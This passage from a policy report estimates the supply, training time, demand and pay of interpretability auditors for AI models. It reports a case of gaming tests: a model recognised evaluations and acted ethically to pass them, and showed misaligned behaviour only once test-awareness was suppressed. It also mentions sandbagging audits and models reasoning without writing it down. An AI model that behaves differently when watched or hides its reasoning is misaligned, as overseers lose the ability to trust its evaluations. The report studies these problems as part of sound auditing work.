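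A doctorate adds several more years of the same kind of practice. A student takes projects from idea to publication, defends them before strangers and has time to find out that some early results were wrong. Nanda, who has only an undergraduate degree, doubts that this is worth the time. He told 80,000 Hours, with a laugh, that the most important thing in his career was not wasting five years on a PhD, though he admits he is biased. His path is also hard to copy because, by his own account, he joined a tiny field just before it grew and so quickly became one of its most experienced people.

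The astrophysicist's success in the Jane Street test suggests that, for auditing, the subject of a doctorate may matter less than the habits it teaches. Nanda expects researchers from other fields to learn faster than novices, though he warns they will have to relearn some of their instincts. The eighth ARENA course included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and twelve of its 26 participants had or were working towards a doctorate, compared with seven of 29 in the previous course. Yet by the end they rated their interpretability skills lower, on average, than the previous group had. They may have learned less or just been harder on themselves.

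A year or so of supervised research probably gives an auditor most of the benefit of a doctorate, so a doctorate isn't a sensible requirement for an audit job. An employer who insists on one will wait years for candidates and turn away people who have already shown they can do the work.

### Whether publishing a paper predicts success at auditing

Employers in interpretability rely heavily on published research because it is hard to fake. It shows that a person can finish a project, write working code and explain the result. It is unclear whether published research also shows that a person would audit well, and no study seems to have compared auditors' publications with their scores in an auditing game.

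The indirect evidence is mixed. The AI Security Institute's auditors were professionals and got most of their final answers wrong, while a newcomer did better than a more careful team of two in the Jane Street test. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, according to Nanda's summary, teams using interpretability came first and third and a team using black-box methods came second, a result he calls a bit ambiguous. These are a handful of cases, and the teams differed in tools, time and luck as well as experience.

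A stronger reason for doubt is that researchers, unlike auditors, choose their own questions. The standard advice is to abandon a question after two weeks if nothing interesting turns up, and someone could follow this advice for a year and publish a good paper from the one project in ten that succeeded. An auditor can't switch to a more rewarding model. The consumer organisation has asked about this assistant and these headphones, and it needs an honest report even if the auditor has found nothing after three months.

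Publication is also an unreliable test of whether a result is true. Nanda cites an experiment at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which found that an independent panel would have rejected half the papers singled out as especially good. He is also sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false. If one of the field's leading groups can publish a false result, a single paper from a new researcher is weak evidence that they know how to avoid a false accusation.

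A publication record is still better than nothing, though an employer can learn much more from some papers than others. A carefully analysed negative result and a paper that overturns an accepted explanation are both good signs, because they require the author to resist a more exciting story. An interviewer could also ask candidates to describe something they believed for weeks and then disproved. Someone who has done serious research should have several examples.

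### How quickly the skills go out of date

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. The team would instead work on safety problems where it could make progress now, and would measure that progress with practical tasks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mainly improving how closely they approximated a model's activations, but found that a closer approximation was little indication of whether the method was useful.

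Practical tasks were much more informative. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, reports that simpler methods such as probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Sparse autoencoders were still good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Someone who spent 2024 learning to build better autoencoders would therefore have had to learn different tools for most audits a year later. In the headphones case, the organisation already suspects something specific, so it should try the simpler methods first. Nanda and colleagues recommend this as a general rule, and would turn to new methods only when the simple ones have failed.

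Their main example is effectively an audit. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared activations from prompts that described a test with activations from prompts that described a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model was working, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

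The arithmetic is the same as in the happy-and-sad exercise, so a trainee could do it after a month. It was harder to see a perfect score and suspect the test. An auditor might need to do this if the shopping assistant recommends headphones fairly whenever the questions look like an experiment. The habit of distrusting perfect scores should stay useful for much longer than current methods for steering a model, which will change.

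Anthropic's interpretability team has now made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly at a full account of models' mechanisms, and now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems, and explain the causes in public. This is close to what an outside auditor does, so people who train for it at a lab will probably be better prepared for outside audits than those who trained on the old research programme.

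His other reason affects what trainees should learn. In 2025 Nanda could tell them that a model's written reasoning would often reveal how it had reached an answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so investigators can learn less from the text. An auditor trained mainly to read written reasoning would already find parts of that training less useful on the newest models. The training may stay useful for longer on a downloadable shopping assistant.

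Courses have to change often because, as ARENA warns, the latest techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months. After its seventh course, ARENA made its largest expansion, adding material on probes, on models that answer questions about another model's activations, and on attribution graphs, which map how a model's components influence one another as it produces an answer. It also wrote five sets of exercises on topics such as interpreting models that reason before they answer. If each set and each of the three interpretability topics takes about one to two days, a graduate of an earlier course would need 8 to 16 working days to catch up. An employer could reasonably set aside two or three weeks a year for each auditor to learn new methods.

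Even the theory behind the methods may change. ARENA teaches superposition, the idea that a network mixes concepts across its neurons so that it can hold more concepts than it has neurons. This is one of the main reasons for using sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to separate the mixed concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the standard evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. He calls this a working hypothesis, but if he is right, studying neurons directly would become more useful, and complete explanations would become more realistic at a time when two leading labs have moved away from seeking them.

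A trainee can't tell which view will prevail, but linear algebra, programming and practice in running careful experiments would be useful under either. A sensible course would spend most of its time on these and teach three or four current methods well enough for trainees to use them. Its teachers would expect to replace some of those methods every year.

### Timetables for three kinds of trainee

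The table gives full-time weeks of training to reach the standard of a practitioner.

| Stage | Software engineer | Machine-learning PhD student | Beginner | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics and statistics | 2–4 | 0 | 26–52 | Judgement |
| Interpretability basics | 4–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 | Nanda's advice and ARENA participants' estimates; judgement for the PhD student |
| Short projects | 2–4 | 1–2 | 2–4 | Nanda's advice; judgement for the PhD student |
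| One full project with a mentor | 12–24 | 6–12 | 12–24 | Length of MATS, then judgement |
| Practice audits with known answers | 12 | 12 | 12 | Judgement |
| **Total** | **32–49** | **20–28** | **56–97** | |

No row in the table measures how long people took to become competent. The estimate for the basics has the firmest support, because Nanda's advice and the participants' estimates roughly agree. The length of a MATS fellowship doesn't show how long training takes, because some fellows will need a second project before they can plan one alone.

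The twelve weeks of practice audits assume ten models at 48 hours each, the time per model in the AI Security Institute's final. About half should have a planted behaviour, and the trainee should learn the answer after each audit. Ten models is a compromise, but it is enough for an employer to notice a serious problem and for the trainee to make mistakes when nobody's reputation is at stake. Someone who guessed on every model would have a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, while an auditor who is right 80% of the time would do so in about two attempts out of three.

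A software engineer will usually find the first two months easy. They can already write reliable code and may know how to run a large model across several machines, which takes most researchers much longer to learn. They are more likely to be weak at experimental design, so the first few weeks should include statistics as well as linear algebra. After about three months, an employer in a hurry could have the engineer run methods that a practitioner has chosen and leave the conclusions to the practitioner.

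The PhD student already knows how companies train models and has probably seen a promising result disappear, so they can skip most of the basics. They might also turn the full project into a thesis chapter. They may still need to learn to judge success by whether they can explain a result and rule out other explanations, because most machine-learning researchers try to raise a score without asking why it went up. The table therefore gives the student as many practice audits as everyone else.

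The beginner's total depends mostly on the first row. Six months is realistic for someone with a numerate degree who has never programmed, and a year for someone who also has to learn the mathematics. Scientists who write code for their research could follow something close to the engineer's timetable. AI tutors may shorten the early stages, but anyone studying in the evenings will take several times as long. A beginner can't go straight to ARENA either, because it expects applicants to program well.

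Applying and waiting to start lengthen all three timetables. Applications for the eighth ARENA course opened three months before it began, and a trainee might have to apply to a fellowship more than once. A consumer organisation that wants to know about the headphones this year should therefore hire someone who already has the skills. If it also wants its own practitioner later, its beginner could start by writing and running the 500 shopping questions.

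## How many people can do this work now, and how many are added each year

About 200 people outside the frontier labs and the interpretability companies probably work mainly on interpretability. Perhaps 40 of them could lead an audit, and about eight could make auditing their main job in the next year. The first figure comes from staff lists and a guess about universities, and could be wrong by a factor of two. The other two depend on untested assumptions and could be wrong by much more.

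### The count from September 2025

The most detailed public list of technical AI safety organisations dates from September 2025. Its compiler searched the web for organisations, estimated their staff numbers from their websites and labelled each by its main subject. Ten are labelled "interpretability", with an estimated total of 122 full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs).

| Organisation | Kind | FTEs, September 2025 | Employees in 2026, where known |
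|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | 40 | |
| Goodfire | Company | 29 | 40 |
| Tilde | Company | 5 | |
| Guide Labs | Company | 4 | |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | 15 | 20 |
| David Bau's group, Northeastern University | University | 12 | |
| Timaeus | Nonprofit | 8 | |
| Max Tegmark's group, MIT | University | 5 | |
| Simplex | Nonprofit | 2 | |
| Decode Research | Nonprofit | 2 | |
| **Total** | | **122** | |

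Without Anthropic's 40, the total is 82, with 38 at companies (29 + 5 + 4) and 44 at nonprofits and universities (15 + 12 + 8 + 5 + 2 + 2). The 44 are the closest thing to a published count of potential outside auditors.

The count is rough because the compiler gave each organisation only one label. Everyone at an interpretability company counts as working on interpretability, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team does not, because the compiler put the company's 30 safety researchers under a general heading. The 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute appear under evaluations, even though some of them use white-box methods.

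The list also has large gaps. The only Chinese technical group it includes is at Peking University. It omits Yonatan Belinkov's group at the Technion and Mor Geva's at Tel Aviv University, both of which publish regularly on interpretability. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. This inflates the total for the whole safety field (about 620 at active organisations) but not the 122, because neither row has the interpretability label.

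Websites are a poor guide to the size of a university group. The list gives 10 people for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but one of its researchers replied that the center had about 18. If the compiler undercounted the Bau and Tegmark groups by the same proportion, they would have about 30 people between them rather than 17.

### What has changed since

Goodfire has grown the most. According to TrueUp, a website that tracks technology jobs, it had 40 employees in mid-2026. At least 13 of its 23 vacancies were in marketing, sales, business operations or personnel, so its research staff will probably grow more slowly than its total headcount. Goodfire also describes some of its team as professors on leave, who could be counted twice, once at the company and once at their universities.

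Transluce is a nonprofit that builds and releases tools for examining AI systems. According to its job advertisement *People Operations Manager*, from about September 2026, it is growing from 20 employees to more than 40 within 12 months. If it succeeds, it will add about as many people as the Bau, Tegmark and Decode Research groups had in total in 2025. But some of the new staff, including the advertised manager, will work in operations.

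The most important omission from the 2025 count is the AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team. Joseph Bloom leads the team, which lists the auditing game on sandbagging among its recent work. The institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which has a June 2026 deadline, describes both white-box and black-box projects. Some use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for misalignment that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal. Others compare how far different companies' models can be monitored through their written reasoning, which needs no access to activations. The institute staffed its game with two teams of three or four people, so ten is a reasonable guess at how many people there work with models' internals.

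With these changes, the count outside the frontier labs rises from 82 to 108, with 11 more people at Goodfire, five more at Transluce and ten at the institute. Of the 108, 49 are at companies and 59 are elsewhere. The compiler estimated that technical AI safety staff were increasing by 21% a year. At that rate, 82 would grow to about 104 over the 15 months to December 2026, which is close to the updated count of 108. Without the institute, the updated count is 98.

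One acquisition could undo much of this. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had spoken several times with Goodfire, which Anthropic already backs. If a frontier lab bought Goodfire, 40 of the 49 people at interpretability companies would become lab employees. Those 40 are more than a third of everyone in the updated count.

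### Universities and the workshop

Universities are the largest source of uncertainty, because most interpretability research groups are not on the list. Suppose 20 more groups around the world have interpretability as a main subject, with an average of five people working on it in each. That would add 100 people to the 17 in the Bau and Tegmark groups. Ten groups of four would add 40, and 40 groups of six would add 240. The rounded totals are 60, 120 or 260 university researchers. Someone could replace this guess with a count in a week or two by going through a year's interpretability papers and recording where each author works.

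Interpretability researchers also work at organisations with other labels. Excluding the frontier labs and the AI Security Institute, these organisations have about 370 people on the list. Some are in university groups that mainly study something else, such as the MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group, with ten people, and Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, with nine. If a tenth of the 370 work mainly on interpretability, they add 37 people. With a few independent researchers included, 40 is a reasonable middle estimate.

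Workshop attendance provides a check that doesn't depend on staff pages. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno), a proposal for the 2026 workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, reports that more than 600 people attended the previous one, at NeurIPS in 2025. Many were probably researchers from other fields who were already at the conference. If half worked mainly on interpretability and a quarter of that half were at frontier labs, about 225 were interpretability researchers from outside the labs.

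The middle estimates above add up to almost the same number, about 230 including the companies. But the workshop can't have attracted every outside researcher, and if only half of them went, there would be 450. The true number is therefore more likely to be above the middle estimate than below it, and a total as low as 130 would be hard to reconcile with 600 people attending the workshop.

### From researchers to available auditors

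Most of these researchers couldn't lead an audit, and most who could are busy. The table estimates how many are left. All the percentages are assumptions made for this estimate, as are the figures for universities, the AI Security Institute and other organisations. The nonprofit row starts from 32 employees and leaves out some who don't do research. The table doesn't include the interpretability companies.

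| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 60 | 120 | 260 |
| Interpretability nonprofits | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| AI Security Institute | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Other organisations and independent researchers | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| **Interpretability researchers** | **105** | **195** | **365** |
| Share able to lead an audit | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **Able to lead an audit** | **about 10** | **about 40** | **about 145** |
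| Share of those free to make it their main job | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Free to do so** | **1** | **8** | **44** |

The share of researchers able to lead an audit is low, mainly because university groups consist largely of students, many of whom are still learning to run a project alone. Other researchers are experienced but work on theory or on tiny networks built for research, and have never investigated a commercial assistant. Even the AI Security Institute's advertisement for a research scientist lists interpretability experience as useful but doesn't require it.

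Results from tests with known answers are also evidence against a high share. Three of roughly 100 entrants fully solved the first large model in the Jane Street test, and the institute's professional auditors got most of their final answers wrong. These tests were difficult, and entrants to a public contest aren't a representative sample of the field, so 3% would be too low. But a figure much above 40% would be hard to defend.

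The number of mentors at MATS, a research fellowship, gives a rough minimum. According to MATS, each cohort of about 120 fellows has about 100 mentors. If a fifth of those mentors work on interpretability, the fellowship trusts 20 people to direct other people's research in the field. Some work at frontier labs, since Dhan's call for MATS applications lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the mentors' employers. If half of the 20 work elsewhere, about ten are outside those labs. Some people who could lead an audit don't mentor in any given summer, so the low estimate of ten practitioners is probably too low.

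The last percentage is the least certain. Professors have to teach, and doctoral students have to finish their theses. Nonprofit staff have research programmes that their funders have already paid for, and the institute's researchers review the labs' risk assessments and advise the British government. Someone who could spend a fortnight checking another person's audit may be unable to take on a series of audits for a year. But the share also depends on how much auditing pays and how long the contracts last. If half of the 40 practitioners were willing to change jobs for the right offer, 20 auditors would be available instead of eight.

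The companies would add about seven practitioners in the middle case, if they have 35 researchers and the same share, one fifth, could lead an audit. The companies might be easier to hire because they sell this kind of work. They would be a sensible choice for the headphones audit, provided the assistant's developer isn't a customer or an investor.

These estimates are less discouraging for the consumer organisation than for a government, because the organisation needs only two practitioners for a few months. It could write to all of the about 40 candidates in the world, and a doctoral student who can't become a full-time auditor may still be available for a summer.

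### What the training programmes produce

The best-known programmes turn away most of their applicants.

| Programme | Applicants | Places | Places as a share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 6.0 (September–October 2025) | | 27 finished | |
| ARENA 7.0 (January–February 2026) | about 370 | 29 finished | 8% |
| ARENA 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 571 | 26 finished | 5% |
| MATS 10.0 (summer 2026) | about 2,200 | about 120 offers | 5% |

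ARENA trained 82 people in ten months, and at one course every four months it would train about 80 a year. Applications rose by more than half between the seventh and eighth courses while the number of finishers fell slightly, so the number of applications doesn't indicate how many people are trained.

ARENA reports that of the 26 people who finished its eighth course, eight were already in AI safety work or fellowships and eight were doctoral students. Six had secured full-time safety jobs before the course began. If the same proportions hold all year, about 30 of the 80 come from outside both groups, and interpretability is one week of the course. A fifth of those 30 would be six people, most of whom would need a fellowship or a research job before they could audit a model. It is better to treat ARENA as a source of applicants for longer programmes than to count its graduates alongside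 theirs.

MATS is larger and longer. It selected its summer 2026 fellows in three stages. An AI model removed applicants who were clearly below the minimum standard, then graded the rest. About 600 advanced to the final stage, in which mentors ranked the people who had applied to work with them. For empirical research, MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 0.6 if their experience was distant from the topics they had applied for. This is a reasonable way to choose fellows who will finish a project in 12 weeks, but it means some arrive partly trained and would have become researchers anyway.

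MATS's published figures don't include the share of fellows who work on interpretability. Interpretability organisations have about a fifth of the staff on the 2025 list (122 of 620), so a fifth is a reasonable middle assumption for MATS too. According to Dhan's message, the programme has had more than 450 researchers since it began. A fifth of them would be about 90 interpretability fellows, including those now at frontier labs. A middle estimate of 40 practitioners outside the labs and companies is at least compatible with that.

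Not every fellow will be able to lead an audit within a year. In a survey MATS sent to its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 12 of the 33 respondents from the two most recent cohorts had published something since the fellowship, as had about two-thirds of the 106 respondents whose cohort MATS could identify. MATS acknowledges that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and the figures count publications on any topic. Publishing a paper is also easier than leading an audit unaided. Assuming that more than half of fellows reach that standard within a year would be optimistic, and 30% seems a fair middle assumption.

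A generous estimate is that other fellowships together add half as many interpretability researchers as MATS. Four that offer technical places (ERA, Pivotal, Apart and PIBBSS) had 234 alumni in a 2025 collection of profiles, compared with 218 for MATS, but some of the 234 worked on policy. Goodfire also has a fellowship in interpretability research.

Adding up fellowship places counts some people more than once. Of the 647 people in that collection, which covered nine fellowships, 139 (21.5%) had attended at least one other fellowship. If each of those 139 attended exactly two, the 647 people took up 786 places, so the number of people is about 82% of the number of places.

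Doctorates are the other main route. If two-thirds of the 120 university researchers are doctoral students and a doctorate takes five years, about 16 finish each year (120 × ⅔ ÷ 5). Some will have worked on theory or on improving a method, so the assumption in the table is that half could lead an audit.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS places a year (two to three cohorts of 120) | 240 | 300 | 360 |
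| Share doing interpretability | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Share able to lead an audit within a year | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| New practitioners from MATS | 5 | 18 | 54 |
| From other fellowships | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| Fellows after removing double counting | 6 | 22 | 66 |
| New PhDs able to lead an audit | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| **New practitioners a year** | **10** | **30** | **83** |

The middle estimate of 30 new practitioners a year is before any of them take jobs at frontier labs, and it looks too high compared with the current number. If there are only 40 practitioners now, adding 30 a year would almost double the number by the end of 2027, whereas growth of about 21% a year, the recent rate for safety organisations, would raise it only to 48. The difference of about 20 people is probably explained both by people going to the labs, to interpretability companies or out of the field, and by training assumptions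 that are too generous. A consumer organisation or a legislature should plan on a net gain of about ten practitioners a year, unless jobs outside the labs become more attractive.

There are enough capable applicants for the number to be higher. About 480 people reached the last stage of the MATS selection in summer 2026 without getting an offer, and at the same assumed share about 100 of them would have done interpretability. Machine-learning consultancies are another possible source, and probably employ about 1,100 people with strong technical research skills (80% range about 250 to 3,200). Eight of these firms attempted a three-day research and engineering trial, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical safety work.

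Consultants already know how to work for a client and meet a deadline, but they would still need most of the training that a software engineer needs, including practice audits. The number of people who can teach them limits how many can be trained. At one mentor for each trainee, close to the MATS ratio, 40 practitioners could train 40 more in a year only if all of them agreed to mentor and some put off auditing to do it.

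### What a Massachusetts-style law would need

The Massachusetts proposal's 120-day limit between evaluations would mean at least three independent evaluations of each large developer a year. It also requires developers to publish a new risk report at least every 180 days and to engage a third party within 30 days of each one. A developer that published only every 180 days would need an extra evaluation between reports to stay within the 120-day limit, making about four evaluations a year.

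California's transparency law, SB 53, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, but also states that no current model reaches its computing threshold. The two claims are hard to reconcile, so the range is only a rough guide. An earlier version of the Massachusetts bill had the same revenue threshold, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. MeriTalk SLG reports that Illinois also uses the same threshold and counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The calculation below uses eight developers.

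It also assumes that every evaluation includes white-box work, which the Massachusetts text allows but doesn't require. The low and middle figures for hours are the two ends of the earlier estimate for one narrow question about one open-weight model. The high figure allows for four such questions, since a frontier developer may have several models and an evaluator may want to test for more than one kind of hidden behaviour. The calculation assumes that a full-time auditor does 1,600 hours of audit work a year, or 40 weeks of 40 hours, and spends the rest of the year on holidays, training and administration.

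| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Evaluations of each developer a year | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| White-box hours per evaluation | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Total hours a year | 2,400 | 12,000 | 64,000 |
| **Full-time auditors needed** | **1.5** | **7.5** | **40** |

In the middle case, the law would require 7.5 full-time auditors and there would be about eight. This near match is a coincidence, and both estimates are too uncertain to show whether there are enough auditors. The possibilities range from one auditor for 40 jobs, if supply is at its low estimate and demand at its high one, to 44 auditors for 1.5 jobs in the opposite case.

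Even if supply truly matched demand, the system would be fragile. One state's law would occupy almost every available practitioner in the world, and two resignations would put the evaluations behind schedule. The proposal's independence rules would probably also bar some of the eight from evaluating particular companies. If they worked in pairs, the timetable would be even harder to meet, because there would be only four teams for eight developers. Each team would have to finish six evaluations a year, at a little over six weeks each.

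If demand were high, at 40 full-time auditors, and a fifth of practitioners were available, the field would need 200 practitioners, five times the middle estimate. Reaching that number would take 16 years at a net gain of ten a year. If better pay and contracts made half of practitioners available, 80 would be enough, and reaching that number would take four years. The quickest way to get more auditors is therefore to hire people who already have the skills, while training matters more over several years.

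Other governments will want the same people. The Illinois compliance audits will need little white-box work, perhaps a week per developer. California may need more. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that California's legislature passed a bill, SB 813, requiring the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. It also reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. Those experts outnumber the practitioners in the middle estimate, but an expert on AI policy or cybersecurity can't replace someone who can run an activation patching experiment.

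Industry groups have used the shortage to argue against the Massachusetts proposal. In July comments on a related bill, two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), argued that the state should first find out "whether qualified and credible auditors exist" and what standards they would apply. This objection is fair for white-box work but much weaker for compliance audits and black-box tests, which many more people can do and which could begin while the number of interpretability auditors grows. Waiting is also risky, because few people will train for a job that no law yet requires and no customer yet pays for.

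The proposal's dates are harder to defend. The Massachusetts Senate text would give the attorney general a year after the act takes effect to produce a plan for developing evaluators, including qualification standards and money for new organisations. But evaluations would begin on 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, so the first evaluators would have to be already trained. A better timetable would start with black-box evaluations and add white-box work after two or three years, once the plan has had time to produce some auditors.

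In the middle case, eight auditors have 12,800 hours a year between them, and work required by the law would take 12,000. The remaining 800 hours would be enough for one thorough headphones audit for the consumer organisation, plus a few weeks for somebody to check it.

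## Recruiting and keeping auditors against lab salaries

The best-funded nonprofits now advertise salaries roughly 10% to 20% below what Anthropic offers interpretability engineers, before counting shares. They can afford auditors but can't find as many as they want. Universities, governments and consumer organisations usually pay less than half as much, and they have to compete with those nonprofits as well as with the labs.

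### What the jobs pay

In January 2026 Anthropic offered interpretability scientists $315,000 to $560,000 a year, and in April it offered interpretability engineers the same. By May a job board's copy of the scientist advertisement listed a range of $350,000 to $850,000, but the page's sidebar still showed the old range, so the higher one is unreliable until Anthropic confirms it.

METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses whether frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, offered technical staff $285,548 to $503,116 in June and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. The job is mainly running evaluations and building the software for them, so Anthropic's engineers are a fairer comparison than its scientists. Transluce's *Research Engineer* advertisement, also from June, offered $250,000 to $500,000 for work closer to auditing, training AI assistants to detect subtle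 behaviour in other models. Goodfire offered $100,000 to $400,000 plus shares in August, in a general advertisement that also covered junior staff.

Public bodies pay much less than the labs. The UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at about £65,000 to £145,000, and may pay more now. The last two rows of the table, for postdocs and for technologists at campaigning organisations, are planning assumptions because pay for these jobs varies a lot by country and employer.

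| Job | Base salary | Date | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interpretability scientist | $315,000–$560,000 (perhaps $350,000–$850,000 since May) | January 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic, interpretability engineer | $315,000–$560,000 | April 2026 | Yes |
| METR, technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | June 2026 | No |
| Transluce, interpretability engineer | $250,000–$500,000 | June 2026 | No |
| Goodfire, general | $100,000–$400,000 | August 2026 | Yes |
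| AI Security Institute, technical staff | about $85,000–$190,000 (at $1.30 to the pound) | 2025 | No |
| Civil-society technologist in the US | $90,000–$150,000 | Assumption | No |
| Postdoc in the US | $65,000–$90,000 | Assumption | No |

METR caught up quickly. An older METR advertisement, which describes labs' safety policies of late 2023 as recent, offered $158,000 to $276,000. By December 2025, METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered $250,000 to $450,000, and $21,000 to anyone who referred a suitable candidate. Six months later the top of the range had reached $503,116, 82% above the top of the older range, and it was unchanged in August. A university or charity whose pay has only kept up with inflation will have fallen far behind in that time.

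### What shares add

Salary comparisons understate the pay gap because lab employees also receive shares. For an engineer, the middle of METR's salary range is about $394,000, 10% below the middle of Anthropic's, about $437,500. If Anthropic adds shares worth $300,000 a year, METR's offer is 47% lower. The $300,000 is only an illustration, since job advertisements don't give the size of share grants. Shares in a private company can also lose value or be hard to sell.

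Shares also give people a reason to delay leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risks of AI after four months there. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, staff must stay for six months before any shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon therefore gave up his whole grant by leaving two months early. Mills notes that others who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. An outside employer recruiting from a lab should ask candidates about vesting dates, because waiting a few months could let a candidate keep valuable shares with little inconvenience to the employer.

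The effect could change if Anthropic completes its planned stock-market listing. Staff who can sell their shares may feel wealthy enough to accept a salary from a nonprofit, or even a consumer organisation. But new recruits would receive shares they could expect to sell, which would make a lab job more attractive to someone finishing a doctorate.

### The cost of a four-person team

A small permanent audit team might consist of two practitioners, a software engineer, and someone who designs the behavioural tests and writes the reports. The table shows what that team would cost at three pay levels, which are the middle of Anthropic's range, the middle of Transluce's range, and an assumed civil-society salary. It adds 30% for employer's taxes, benefits and an office, and $100,000 a year for rented computing power. It assumes each person does 1,600 hours of audit work a year, as in the earlier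 estimate of demand.

| | Anthropic pay | Transluce pay | Civil-society pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary per person | $437,500 | $375,000 | $120,000 |
| Four salaries | $1,750,000 | $1,500,000 | $480,000 |
| Taxes, benefits and office | $525,000 | $450,000 | $144,000 |
| Computing power | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total a year** | **$2,375,000** | **$2,050,000** | **$724,000** |
| Cost per hour of audit work | $371 | $320 | $113 |
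| **One audit of 100 to 500 hours** | **$37,000–$186,000** | **$32,000–$160,000** | **$11,000–$57,000** |

The consumer organisation shouldn't hire a team to answer one question about headphones. At Transluce's level of pay, it could buy an audit for $32,000 to $160,000 if someone offered one. The costs in the right-hand column are lower only if people with the skills will accept $120,000.

These prices also hold only if the team is busy all year. Its 6,400 hours would cover about 13 audits of 500 hours each. If it did only four in its first year, each would cost more than $500,000 at Transluce's pay. A new team therefore needs a funder who will pay for idle months, or other work to fill them.

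Audits of closed models cost more because the auditor has to protect the developer's secrets. *METR — Unlimited PTO Jobs*, a job board's profile of METR, lists a salary of $492,000 to $578,000 for its head of information security. That person could cost as much as four civil-society technologists. An auditor of an open-weight assistant only has to keep the findings secret until publication.

Auditors' pay would be a small expense for large developers. The middle estimate of demand under a law like the Massachusetts proposal was 7.5 full-time auditors for eight developers. At Transluce's pay plus 30%, they would cost about $3.7 million a year, or $460,000 per developer. That is less than 0.1% of the $500 million revenue threshold for counting a developer. Even the high estimate of 40 auditors would cost each developer about $2.4 million, or 0.5% of that threshold. A state could raise the money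 through a levy, which would also keep auditors from depending on the companies they audit. Cost is therefore a weak objection to white-box audits, at least for companies of this size, and finding 40 auditors would be much harder than paying them.

### Whether money would solve the problem

METR is the best test of recruiting against lab salaries, because it has money and still wants more staff. It had about 35 staff in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that it would ideally grow to many times that size and could raise the money to do so, but that a lack of people was holding it back. Her remarks come from 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, added that the shortage limited which questions the team could study, particularly about how models reason internally.

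However, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes strong interest from candidates. It says METR hired excellent researchers, including some from leading PhD programmes, and moved some of its best contractors into permanent jobs. The report is written for METR's supporters, so it would naturally emphasise successes, while an interview about a talent shortage would emphasise difficulties. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation can fill its vacancies and still be much smaller than it wants to be.

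Barnes's remark could mean that very few people can do the work at any salary, or that enough people can but prefer to stay at a lab, with its shares and newer models. Training would address the first problem and better jobs the second. Chris Painter, METR's president, leans towards the second explanation. According to 金融界, he thinks more lab employees might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, even though METR offers similar salaries but no shares. He expects the field could then grow very quickly.

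There is some reason to believe him. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter in July warning that AI might be advancing faster than people can control it. If 1% of them moved to outside audit work, that would add 13 people, more than the eight who are probably available now. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares, and most of the signatories probably don't work on interpretability.

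METR can treat people as its main limit because its pay range already starts at $285,548, so its experience doesn't show that poorer organisations could ignore pay. Someone with that offer would give up more than $165,000 a year by taking a $120,000 job at a consumer organisation. The consumer organisation also has to compete with Transluce, which could hire all eight practitioners thought to be available for its planned expansion.

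A funder who pays for higher salaries at one outside organisation may only draw auditors away from another. The money adds to the total number of outside auditors if it attracts someone from a lab, keeps someone who was about to join one, or persuades a person from another science to retrain. A funder could ask grantees to record where each recruit came from, to see whether the money had increased the number of auditors or only raised their pay.

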